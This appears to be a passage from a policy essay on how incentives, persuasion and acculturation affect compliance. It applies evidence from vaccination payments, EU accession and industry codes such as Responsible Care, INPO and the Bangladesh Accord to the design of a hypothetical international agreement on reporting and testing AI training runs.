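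The best evidence against a general backlash comes from Sweden. *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues, 2023) followed 5,019 people, of whom 1,131 had been randomly offered 200 kronor (about $24) to get a first COVID-19 vaccination. The offer had raised first doses by four percentage points. People who received it were no less willing than the others to get a second or third dose without payment, which suggests that it had not damaged their sense of duty. They also gave blood as often, felt as much moral obligation to get vaccinated and trusted vaccine providers as much. The study was large enough to rule out even a fall of 0.2 standard deviations in any of these.

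The Swedish researchers did not check whether paying one person discourages others. Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination*, in Ravensburg, a German city with about 41,500 adult residents. They randomly chose addresses where one resident would get a letter offering up to €40. The offer had no clear effect on the people who received it. Among the people they lived with, 1.0 percent got a booster at the advertised clinics, compared with 1.3 percent of people at other addresses. This gap disappeared when the researchers included clinics that the city added later. The first clinic had long queues, so some people may have waited for a later one.

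Conservation payments are a closer parallel to a treaty reward that ends. In *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025) combined experiments in which 2,894 farmers, fishers and other resource users made more than 44,000 decisions. The payments increased conservation, and after they stopped, people on average did not conserve less than if they had never been paid. The researchers warn that the experiments may be a poor guide to real programmes.

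### Incentives that strengthen commitment

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty experiments with more than 26,000 participants in 36 countries and found both crowding out and crowding in. About 31 percent of the experiments showed some crowding in. We can't infer from this how often it happens elsewhere, because researchers chose games in which people had reasons to be generous.

In one of these experiments, rural Colombians decided how much to take from a shared resource. Without a fine, they took 44 percent less than selfish players would have. With a small fine, they took 55 percent less than selfish players would have under the same fine. A larger fine made almost no further difference, so the fine seems to have worked as a reminder that overuse hurts everyone.

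Penalties can also protect people who cooperate from those who don't. Japanese students contributed more to a common fund when they knew the experimenters would punish others who did not contribute, even though they could not be punished themselves. They apparently wanted to cooperate but did not want to be taken advantage of. This may be the most useful result for arms control, because many governments would give up a weapon if they were confident that their rivals had done the same. Inspections and penalties may therefore strengthen a willing government's commitment even if it would never have cheated.

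It also matters who chooses the penalty. A mild fine for Swiss students who contributed too little made no clear difference when experimenters imposed it, but students complied much more when they had voted for it. Treaty members that agree on penalties for themselves are roughly like the students who voted, though a weak state that signs under pressure may feel that the penalty was imposed on it.

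### From people to governments

A state's officials and voters have moral motives that incentives can crowd out, even though the state itself has no conscience. Public bodies sometimes respond to fines much as the Haifa parents did. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes mention that fines meant to shorten hospital stays in Norway lengthened them instead, while England greatly shortened stays with a policy that appealed to hospital managers' pride and shame.

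They also describe an experiment closer to international politics, in which researchers asked Jewish settlers in the West Bank, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students how they would react if their leaders compromised on issues such as Jerusalem. About half of each group regarded their side's claims as sacred. These people expressed more anger, and more support for violence, when the compromise came with money for their own side. Offering a government aid in exchange for such a concession may therefore make the concession harder for its public to accept.

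Rewards could also weaken acculturation. Suppose 60 of 100 governments keep a norm out of conviction, and a rich country starts paying every government that keeps it. If observers then think only half of the 60 are sincere, they will count only 30 real supporters. A hesitant government that would have joined on seeing 40 sincere supporters no longer has that reason to join, though it may join for the money.

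Crowding out is probably weaker among governments, however. They bargain all the time, so an offer of aid is less likely to offend them than an offer of cash is to offend a volunteer. The money usually goes to the treasury, not to the official whose conscience is at stake. Most importantly, outsiders tend to use rewards and threats on governments that don't want to comply. The nationalist politicians in Kelley's cases had little willingness of their own to let Russian speakers become citizens, so there was little for the offer of membership to crowd out. The danger is greater when a donor starts paying a government that was keeping the norm anyway.

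### After the European Union had paid

The countries that joined the EU offer a test of whether rewards weaken commitment, because they received their main reward on the day of admission. A government that then reverses its concessions may be returning to what it wanted all along. In that case it had not internalized the norms, but the reward did not make anything worse. Crowding out would mean that the government's commitment fell below its level before the reward was offered.

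Suppose a country scores 40 for its treatment of minorities before the EU offers membership, and 70 on the day it joins. If its score later settles at 55, it has kept half of the improvement. If its score settles at 30, the offer may have weakened any commitment the country started with. But if similar countries that never received the offer also ended up 10 points below their scores from before the offer, something else probably caused the decline.

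Latvia and Estonia kept the looser citizenship rules they had adopted under EU pressure, and later went further. Estonia began giving citizenship automatically to the children of stateless residents in 2016, and Latvia did the same for children born from 2020. Both had joined the EU in 2004, so admission was no longer an incentive. Slovakia slipped back a little in 2009, when it reintroduced fines for breaking its state language law, but its next government reduced them.

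The two Baltic countries weakened other minority rights below their earlier level. Both passed laws in 2022 to move all schools to teaching in the national language, a bigger change than any government had carried out in the 1990s. In 2025 Estonia ended the right of residents with Russian or Belarusian citizenship to vote in local elections, which they had held since the 1990s. Crowding out is an unlikely explanation, because these changes came about two decades after admission and followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

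Democracy in general held up at first. Schimmelfennig's 2005 study of membership incentives came too early to show what would happen without them. In 2010 the political scientists Philip Levitz and Grigore Pop-Eleches found that reform in the new member states had slowed after admission but had not generally reversed.

Hungary did then become less democratic. It had held free elections in 1990, three years before the EU made democracy a formal condition of membership, so its early commitment did not depend on the reward. After Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, it rewrote the constitution, forced older judges to retire and tightened its control of the media. In 2019 the monitoring organization Freedom House rated Hungary below "free" for the first time since its transition to democracy. In Poland, the Law and Justice party governed from 2015 to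 2023 and brought the constitutional court under its influence, though Freedom House continued to rate the country as free.

Hungary therefore passes the first test for crowding out. Ivan Krastev and Stephen Holmes argue in *The Light That Failed* (2019) that years of having to imitate the West left many people in the region humiliated and resentful. If they are right, the demand to conform helped discredit the norms it was supposed to spread. But Estonia and Slovenia joined the EU in the same year under the same conditions without a comparable decline, and elected leaders have dismantled checks on their power in countries to which the EU never offered membership, such as Venezuela. Fidesz itself belonged to the Liberal International, a federation of liberal parties, until 2000.

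The simpler, material explanation is that a government that wanted to control the courts had as little to fear from the EU as the Haifa parents had from the day-care centres. The EU cannot expel a member, and it can suspend a member's voting rights only if the other governments agree unanimously that the member has seriously breached EU values. Hungary and Poland promised to protect each other.

Later events also fit this explanation. In October 2021 the EU's top court began fining Poland €1 million a day over a disciplinary chamber for judges, while the EU held back a much larger sum in recovery money. Poland abolished the chamber in 2022. Hungary changed its rules on judges in 2023, and the European Commission released about €10 billion. Both governments conceded as little as they could, and most of their changes lasted until they lost elections. But the pressure seems to have won concessions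 without provoking a larger backlash.

On this evidence, new members kept some concessions, reversed others, and in a few cases fell below where they had started. Only those few cases could be evidence of crowding out, and another cause explains each decline at least as well.

### What order and framing change

Keeping incentives small to avoid weakening commitment can be a mistake. Among the captains, the smallest fines did all of the harm and none of the good. Gneezy and Rustichini found something similar when they gave students an IQ test. Students who received a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than students who were offered no extra money. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare the problem to that of a doctor who learns that a drug is weaker than expected and may either stop prescribing it or prescribe a larger dose.

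The effects of an incentive can also outlast it. Australian students contributed much more to a common fund after reading one sentence explaining that everybody would gain if everybody contributed. The experimenters then imposed a minimum contribution, which raised the total further. When they removed it, contributions fell to 20 percent below their level with the sentence alone. In another experiment, however, students who had paid fines imposed by other students went on contributing more after the fines ended than students who had faced only disapproval.

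These results suggest making the case for a norm before adding a penalty, and presenting the penalty as protection for members that keep their word. No experiment has tested that order on governments, though. Sometimes a reward has to come first, as it probably did in Ukraine.

Outsiders also don't control how a reward looks to the public. When Dzurinda disclaimed responsibility for Slovakia's language requirement, he was protecting himself from nationalist voters. But a leader who presents a law as somebody else's demand gives citizens no reason to think it is right. If leaders do this for years, few people may defend the law once the country has received the reward, even if the reward itself never changed anyone's mind.

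## Treaty design under each pathway

Governments writing a treaty must decide when to argue and when to penalize. They must also decide whether membership should depend on conduct, how precise the duties should be, and how to monitor and enforce them. Goodman and Jinks examined these last three problems in 2004 and found that the pathways imply inconsistent solutions.

An imaginary agreement can show how design choices differ under each pathway, though it is not a forecast of what governments will sign. Its members report every training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and they let outside testers examine the model before its developer releases it. Reaching that threshold would take 20,000 chips about five months if each did 400 trillion useful operations a second.

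### Who may join

A treaty that relies on material pressure should make membership valuable and hard to get. Members of the imaginary agreement might sell advanced chips only to one another, and admit a country only after it had reported its training runs and hosted testers for a year. Members should get as much as they can from a country before admitting it, because they lose much of their leverage afterwards, as the Council of Europe did with Romania.

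In a 1998 article on how multilateral agreements grow, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave another reason to start with a small group. Suppose seven countries disagree about how long testers should have with a new model, and prefer 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 weeks. If all seven join and decide by majority, they will settle on six weeks, because four of them would vote down anything longer and four would vote down anything shorter. If only the three strictest countries found the agreement, they will settle on ten weeks and can require later members to accept that. They also need to make the rule hard to amend, because if they admit the countries that prefer four and six weeks, three of the five members will want to cut the period to eight.

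Persuasion can work only if the doubters take part in the talks. Officials from a country that has never admitted a tester are the ones who need to hear the arguments, so a good record would be a poor condition for entry. The agreement could instead accept any country willing to send technical officials. But Checkel's committees suggest that persuasion works better in small groups, so the agreement could do most of its work in groups of about ten. It would still need some way to remove delegates who came only to delay the talks or to learn about their rivals' models.

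Acculturation favours open membership even more strongly, since officials can't absorb the habits of a group they never meet. Each extra member also enlarges the audience, and a government that cares about its image has more to lose in front of 150 others than in front of six. Johnston points out that theories of socialization call into question negotiation theorists' usual preference for small groups, which they hold because every extra member makes a bargain harder to reach and cheating harder to spot.

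Open membership has two drawbacks even for acculturation. Newcomers copy existing members, so if the early members sign and then report nothing, newcomers will learn that this is normal. A government that wants to rank above its neighbours may also prefer an exclusive group, though India's reaction to the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how exclusion can backfire.

### How precise the duties should be

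Duties enforced by material pressure must be precise, for the same reason that sanctions need clear demands. Any ambiguity also gives reluctant members an excuse not to impose a penalty. The agreement would have to specify what counts as one training run, who must report it and by what day.

Precise rules are also easier to avoid. If developers must report any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁵, or split the work into two runs of 6 × 10²⁵ and combine the results. The threshold can go out of date too. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and its developer will no longer have to report it.

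A treaty built for persuasion can state its purpose and leave more to members' judgment. Members might promise to report any training run that could produce a seriously dangerous model, and to explain their reasons when they leave one out. These explanations are useful because other members can question them. A delegate who has to explain why a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations was harmless may end up thinking about its dangers instead of whether it fell below a numerical threshold. But a government acting in bad faith can keep producing explanations indefinitely.

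Acculturation works better when duties are easy to accept at first. Britain would probably have ratified a shorter and vaguer Genocide Convention sooner, but such a treaty would also have required less. Members would have to tighten the duties later, because the evidence on ratification gives little reason to expect governments to do more of their own accord.

Vague treaty language can also make it harder for states to copy one another. An official in a small ministry who wants to follow other countries needs a form to fill in and a model law to translate. So the treaty could leave open how much each member must do while still specifying how to do it.

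### Monitoring and breaches

Suppose a member would gain 30 points by hiding a run and lose 100 if the others cut off its chips. If the others always impose the penalty, hiding leaves the member worse off on average once inspectors have more than a 30 percent chance of finding the run. If they impose it half the time, the inspectors need more than a 60 percent chance. If they impose it a quarter of the time, even perfect inspection isn't enough, because the expected loss is only 25 points.

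Negotiators can therefore gain as much from making penalties reliable as from hiring better inspectors. One way is to make the penalty the default, the reverse of the European Union rule that let Poland protect Hungary. Under the World Trade Organization's rules, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. A determined member can still obstruct enforcement. In 2019 the United States left the organization's appeals body unable to hear cases by refusing to approve new judges.

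The enforcement deficit might be smaller than it is for human rights, because a dangerous model could harm people in every member country.

A treaty designed for persuasion would use monitoring mostly to give evidence to people who can discuss it. Testers from several countries would work alongside the developer and report to a small, closed meeting. After a breach, the other members would ask the government responsible what went wrong, since it might have misread the rule or lacked the staff to apply it.

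Acculturation requires officials to see what their peers are doing and to know that their peers can see them. Every member would host testers on a fixed schedule, like that of the UN's Universal Periodic Review, and the secretariat would publish the results side by side.

How the secretariat describes those results could strongly affect compliance. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues put up signs in Arizona's Petrified Forest, where visitors steal pieces of fossil wood. Visitors stole about 8 percent of the marked pieces left along the path when a sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, but less than 2 percent when a sign simply asked them not to take any. Honest members who read that most others are hiding runs could similarly conclude that they are the exception. If 40 of 50 members have reported on time, the secretariat should put that number in its headline.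 If only ten have, no honest headline would help, and the secretariat may do better to delay the comparison until more members have the staff to comply.

### Three versions of one agreement

| | Material pressure | Persuasion | Acculturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Countries that have already reported runs and hosted testers for a year | Any country that sends technical officials | Every country, with the most admired ones first |
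| Main attraction | Access to members' advanced chips | Evidence and expert advice | Standing among other members |
| Duty to report | Every run above 10²⁶ operations, within 14 days of its start | Any run that could be seriously dangerous, with reasons for leaving one out | "Large" runs, on a standard form; members define the word more strictly later |
| Outside testers | Independent inspectors get ten weeks before release | Visiting experts work with the developer | Testers visit every member on a fixed calendar |
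| Test results | Go to a panel that rules on breaches | Stay inside a small group | Appear in public beside other members' results |
| After a breach | Chip sales stop unless members vote to continue them | Private discussion and technical help | Public questions from other governments |

### Where the versions conflict

The three versions conflict most over test results. Suppose an engineer admits to visiting testers that nobody on the team understands why the model passed a safety test. In the persuasion version, this starts a useful conversation. In the acculturation version, it could worsen the country's published result, and in the material version, the country could lose its chips. An engineer who knows that will say less, so the testers will learn less about the model.

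The membership rules conflict too. If everyone can join and every member can buy chips, countries will join for the chips and have little reason to report anything. If countries must prove themselves before joining, most of the governments that most need persuading will be outside. Open membership also brings in many countries that have nothing to report. Suppose 150 countries join and only eight of them host runs above the threshold. The other 142 comply simply because they have no such runs. They add to the audience, but the agreement could have a 95 percent compliance rate even if none of the eight complied.

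A precise threshold with an automatic penalty also encourages governments to send lawyers to meetings where a treaty based on persuasion would need scientists. Offering access to chips could crowd out governments' existing willingness to comply.

*Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights* calls for research on how treaty design might worsen or reduce such interactions. So far, negotiators have mostly had to work from examples.

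### Combining them

Negotiators could avoid some of these conflicts by placing conditions on the treaty's benefits instead of on participation. Any country could attend the expert meetings, but only countries that reported their training runs and admitted testers could buy chips. Members would lose a little leverage, because governments that care about status also value being included in the meetings.

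The ozone treaties combined features in roughly this way. The 1985 Vienna Convention committed members to cooperate on research but required no cuts. The 1987 Montreal Protocol set precise limits on ozone-depleting chemicals and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Any country could join if it accepted the duties. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them. A committee usually answered breaches with a plan for returning to compliance. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. But chemical companies could soon sell substitutes, so the sacrifice was probably much smaller than giving up a lead in AI would seem to a government that believed it was in a race.

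Private and public review are harder to combine, though separate institutions can help. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976, while the Federal Aviation Administration keeps its power to punish. Pilots had been reluctant to confide in the agency that could take away their licences. An AI agreement could similarly keep its expert group separate from its inspectors. Governments would find this separation harder to trust than pilots do, because a rival's delegate who hears something in confidence will still know it when voting on penalties.

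The other option is to do things in sequence. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, began checking countries' safety oversight in the 1990s with voluntary, confidential assessments. It made audits compulsory in 1999 and later began to publish results. An AI agreement could follow the same order, since a secretariat can publish results it once kept private but can't make published ones secret again. Membership raises a similar problem, because founders can open a closed agreement whenever they like but will struggle to expel a country they admitted too early.

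Before deciding which measures come first, negotiators need to know whether a member gains by hiding training runs while the others report theirs. If it does, Alvarez's warning about prisoner's dilemmas applies, and the treaty probably needs some inspection and penalties from the start, if only to reassure the honest members. If the main problem is that governments don't know what to look for, the expert meetings can come first. In either case, specialists have to agree early on how to count a run, because without a common method nobody can compare members or prove a breach.

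### Designing for a slow norm

Some of these choices may depend on how quickly conduct must change. Goodman and Jinks were willing to wait decades for acculturation, but they allow that material pressure and persuasion may sometimes work faster. An agreement could therefore begin with chip sales and expert meetings, then rely on habit to sustain the change.

The examples of fast acculturation offer limited encouragement. Decolonization moved quickly. Seventeen African countries became independent in 1960, and that December the UN General Assembly called for an end to colonialism with no votes against. But wars and the expense of empire also contributed. A government also grants independence or women's suffrage once, in public, and can't easily take either back. Members of the AI agreement would have to report again with every new training run, often when nobody outside the company knew about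 it. Signatures could spread within two years, and we would still know very little about whether members were reporting.

The countries that matter most may also be the slowest to conform. Koh argued that a state's social position affects how it responds to social pressure, citing the United States, China and North Korea, and Goodman and Jinks agreed. Pressure from many countries without big training runs might influence most of a treaty's members but have little effect on the few that have them.

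A norm that spreads slowly also shouldn't depend on a fixed compute threshold. If the computing needed for a given ability kept halving every year, it would fall by a factor of about a million in twenty years, and an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁰. Governments used to reporting training runs above 10²⁶ operations would then be following a rule that missed the models it was written to cover. The treaty could instead make reporting and outside testing permanent duties, and put the threshold in an annex that a technical committee revises every year. That would give the committee a good deal of power, and members would have to decide at the outset whether a government could refuse a new threshold.

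## Industry codes and their effect on firms

Companies carry out most of the activities that safety treaties regulate, such as making ozone-depleting chemicals or training AI models. In some industries, they also write their own rules and promise to follow them. These self-regulatory codes may go further than the law, or they may just help companies avoid legislation.

### Pressure on a firm

Coercion, acculturation and persuasion all operate within an industry. Coercion comes from regulators, who can close a plant, insurers, who can raise premiums, and customers, who can buy elsewhere. Acculturation comes from other firms. A chief executive whose firm has the worst safety record among its peers will probably feel the loss of standing, even if nobody outside that group finds out. Persuasion comes through professional training, where many engineers learn that certain risks are unacceptable,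 a belief they keep when they change employers.

A national regulator has powers over a company that no international body has over a government, but competition law often limits how far a trade association can punish its members. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the American chemical industry's association relied instead on embarrassment and advice, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association held thousands of meetings a year, where leading firms could identify lagging ones.

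### Why firms sign

A firm can benefit from its trade association's lobbying without joining, so an association that adds safety duties risks losing members. Nash, who compared American trade associations, finds that they have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts. The chemical industry was one. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one company from another. Firms that share a bad reputation in this way may sign a code to forestall new laws.

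Firms may also sign industry codes to protect a reputation they share. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, cite a study in which one company's drug recall lowered the value of 50 rivals' shares by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company that had made them.

Sharing a reputation creates a free-rider problem. Suppose 100 chemical companies share a reputation, and any company that spends 5 points on safety makes that reputation worth 20 points more to the industry as a whole. A company with 1 percent of the industry's sales gets 0.2 of those points, so it won't spend the 5. A company with 30 percent gets 6 points, so it will, and the small company benefits without spending anything.

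A firm with good safety practices may also sign to show customers that it is better than its rivals. This works only if worse firms stay out. Suppose membership is worth 10 points to each firm if all the members are safe, but only 5 if half of them are. A safe firm gives up 6 points to meet the code, while an unsafe firm gives up 1 to fill in the forms. If equal numbers of each join, the safe firms lose a point each and have reason to leave. Once they do, customers have no reason to think a member is safe. Economists call this adverse selection. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds moral hazard, in which a firm joins and then makes less effort because membership protects it from criticism.

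### Responsible Care

The chemical association adopted its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989. Every member had to accept ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The code specified which procedures a firm had to set up, but not how much pollution it had to cut. A company could meet the duty to reduce waste by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress, and in the first decade the association expelled nobody for failing to comply.

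King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions data that American plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Large, well-known firms were more likely to belong, as the free-rider example would predict, and so were firms that polluted more than similar companies. But the clean firms did not leave in response, and the mix of members stayed fairly stable.

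Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, the yearly improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by only about 2 among members. The whole industry's emissions nearly halved during the study, so a member could truthfully advertise large cuts that the code had not caused.

The evidence that the code failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, though few firms joined or left after 1990, so this test had few cases to draw on. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, also object that the main comparison did not correct for firms' reasons for joining and that its production data were unreliable, because a plant whose production fell by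 a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Their own study tried to correct for selection by using pressure on a company's other plants. A company that must clean up a plant in New Jersey has more reason to join the code, but that pressure doesn't directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. The study still found no benefit on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants emitted 7 to 9 percent more toxic air pollution for their size than equivalent plants owned by non-members. A later estimate of the difference for all toxic pollution was about 15 percent.

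The same researchers found more encouraging results for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran 2013), which covered 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Their main estimate is that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 percent. A second method also found a reduction, but less than a quarter as large. The main estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution affects accidents only by making firms join the code. This is doubtful, because new equipment bought to reduce pollution may also be less likely to explode. Perhaps firms used what they learned about explosions because an explosion destroys their own equipment, while routine emissions mostly harm other people.

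Responsible Care did help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that one firm's accidents did more damage to other chemical firms after a major crisis, and less after the code began. While a fishing community can protect its fish only by catching fewer of them, King and Lenox had worried that a trade association could protect its industry's reputation by changing what people think, without changing how firms behave.

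### When outsiders began to check

In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman replied that a modern management system had replaced the programme's old codes. From 2005, every member also had to be certified by an outside auditor, which seemed to answer the main criticism.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others in the industry, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found that third-party certification had no detectable average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found none on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest effect. But the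 auditors were certifying management systems, and a firm can have an excellent one without an ambitious emissions target.

The industry still presents its members' progress as a success. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 percent fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without figures for similar firms outside the programme, we can't tell what the programme contributed.

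### ISO 14001

The International Organization for Standardization launched a more promising standard, ISO 14001, in 1996. It also requires a management system and sets no limits on pollution. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied 3,709 American facilities, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. On average, the facilities violated air pollution rules for 11 percent of the time in 2000 and 2001. Certification reduced this by an estimated 8 percentage points, or nearly two months over the two years, with a margin of error running from about a week to about three and a half months.

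Potoski and Prakash controlled for each facility's earlier violations and inspections, and modelled its decision to seek certification. One version of the model assumes that emissions affect compliance only by influencing whether a facility seeks certification. That assumption is questionable because a badly run plant may both pollute more and break more rules. They got similar results without it, but their model then relies on the assumption that unmeasured differences between facilities follow a particular statistical distribution.

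Potoski and Prakash suggest that audits discourage cheating and that a management system catches accidental violations. Setting up an ISO 14001 system and having it audited could cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. *Covenants with weak swords*, a separate paper on more than 3,000 facilities, found that certified facilities also reduced emissions more than uncertified ones, though other research on emissions has had mixed results.

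The disappointing results of certification in the chemical industry suggest that audits alone do not explain this. Facilities chose ISO 14001 knowing that it involved an audit, while the chemical association imposed audits on firms that had often joined for other reasons. Customers may matter too. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that how fully certified firms in China complied depended on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them, and what penalties the firms expected.

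### When firms keep a promise to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American facilities that had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would look for, report and correct their own violations. In return, the agency offered lower penalties. Short and Toffel used records from 1993 to 2003 to examine which facilities then improved their compliance.

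Facilities were more likely to keep their promise to self-regulate when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. The second finding fits the research on crowding out, but regulators may simply have threatened the facilities they trusted least. Facilities with poor records were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a firm's sense of duty but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

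In Potoski and Prakash's data, leniency was also associated with worse compliance. Facilities in states that protected firms from punishment for violations the firms found in their own audits spent about 6 percentage points more of their time out of compliance than facilities in other states. States with worse compliance may have been more likely to pass such laws, so the laws may not have caused the difference.

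### The nuclear operators who inspect one another

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, electric utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran an American nuclear plant joined. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* puts INPO's initial budget at $11 million a year. INPO's founding chairman said that every operator was "a hostage of each other licensee" because an accident at any plant would affect all the others. Drawing on well over 100 interviews, Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, credited INPO with a dramatic improvement in how the industry handled safety.

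About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff on loan from other companies. They watch people work and read the records, then grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shows them to the chief executives at an annual meeting, so an executive with a bad grade has to sit among the people whose companies would suffer if his reactor failed.

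A bad grade can also raise an operator's premiums, because the operators' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets them. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO, and Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the government regulator, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Federal law makes all the operators contribute if the costs of a serious accident at one plant exceed that plant's own insurance.

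INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988 INPO sent the owner's board a harsh report on the company's top managers, and the chairman and president soon left.

People who admire INPO disagree about why it works. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the involvement of top executives and frank private reviews rather than federal authority or costly penalties. King and Lenox put more weight on the threat of intervention by the Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice given the Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. Both explanations can be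 right, because executives may listen to their peers more carefully when they know the Commission might step in. The utilities also faced little competition at the time, so they lost less by helping one another than chemical companies would have.

The most commonly cited evidence of INPO's success is that American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90 percent by the late 2000s. These figures measure reliability rather than safety, although unplanned shutdowns did become much rarer. Because all the operators joined at once, there are no similar American plants outside INPO to compare them with. The government also tightened its rules after the accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry had to protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants.

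Secrecy is the other main criticism. The campaign group Public Citizen tried to obtain INPO's reports from the regulator, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold them. Defenders reply that secrecy keeps staff candid, as with pilots' confidential reports, but residents near a plant then have to trust an institute that the plant's owners pay for. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO's reviewers nor government inspectors had caught the damage in time.

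### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered the workers back inside. Auditors had inspected two of the building's factories under a business-run code for working conditions, but the code did not cover the building's structural safety.

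Within weeks, clothing companies and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies eventually joined, and it covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers. The Accord was a contract under which companies paid for independent engineers to inspect their suppliers and publish the results. Companies also had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. Companies and unions had equal numbers of votes on the governing committee, which had a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization.

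If a company broke the agreement, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the award. They brought two cases in 2016, and both ended in settlements. In one, a clothing brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at more than 150 factories.

The threat of losing customers was the main pressure on factory owners. If a factory refused repairs, every company in the Accord stopped buying from it, so a buyer could insist on a fire door without losing its supplier to a less demanding rival. Persuasion, through safety training and worker committees, played a smaller part.

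By spring 2018, factories covered by the Accord had fixed about 85 percent of the hazards found in the first inspections, although most still had at least one repair to finish. The Accord's defenders also point out that no covered factory had collapsed. That is weaker evidence than the repairs, because disasters like Rana Plaza are rare even in unsafe buildings. In July 2021 a fire killed more than 50 people at a food factory near Dhaka, where workers were trapped behind a locked exit. The Accord did not cover food factories, only garment factories, so it seems unlikely that Bangladeshi factories had become safe for some more general reason.

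A rival scheme provides the best argument against crediting the binding contract with the repairs. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no equal vote and no right to take its members to arbitration. In 2018 it reported that its factories had completed 93 percent of repairs. Some factories supplied members of both schemes, so the two figures partly describe the same work. The Alliance might also have done less without a stricter competitor. But its results suggest that inspections and the threat of losing customers led to much of the repair work in both schemes.

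An experiment with the Alliance's members supports this. The economist Laura Boudreau worked with 29 buyers, who enforced Bangladesh's law on worker safety committees at factories chosen at random from 84 of their suppliers. Compliance with the law rose and safety improved slightly, with no loss of jobs or wages. Badly managed factories did not improve, and Short and Toffel found something similar for American facilities with poor records.

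Factory owners complained that foreign buyers demanded costly repairs while pressing for lower prices, and that the Accord, a foreign-run body, was doing a government's job. After a long court dispute, a local council of owners, brands and unions took over the inspections in 2020. Labour groups worried that the owners would make them less strict. The Accord's precise duties also left gaps. Its inspections had not included boilers, and in 2017 one exploded at a factory it covered, killing 13 people.

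### Features of codes that changed conduct

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King (of King and Lenox) gives his own list of what effective programmes share, including outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for making new rules. The evidence for these and other features is uneven.

| Feature | Evidence for it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
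| An outsider can make bad conduct costly | INPO, the Accord, Short and Toffel, and Boudreau's experiment; missing from early Responsible Care | Moderate: different methods agree, but only one study is an experiment |
| Independent inspectors look at actual conditions | INPO and the Accord | Weak to moderate: mostly case histories |
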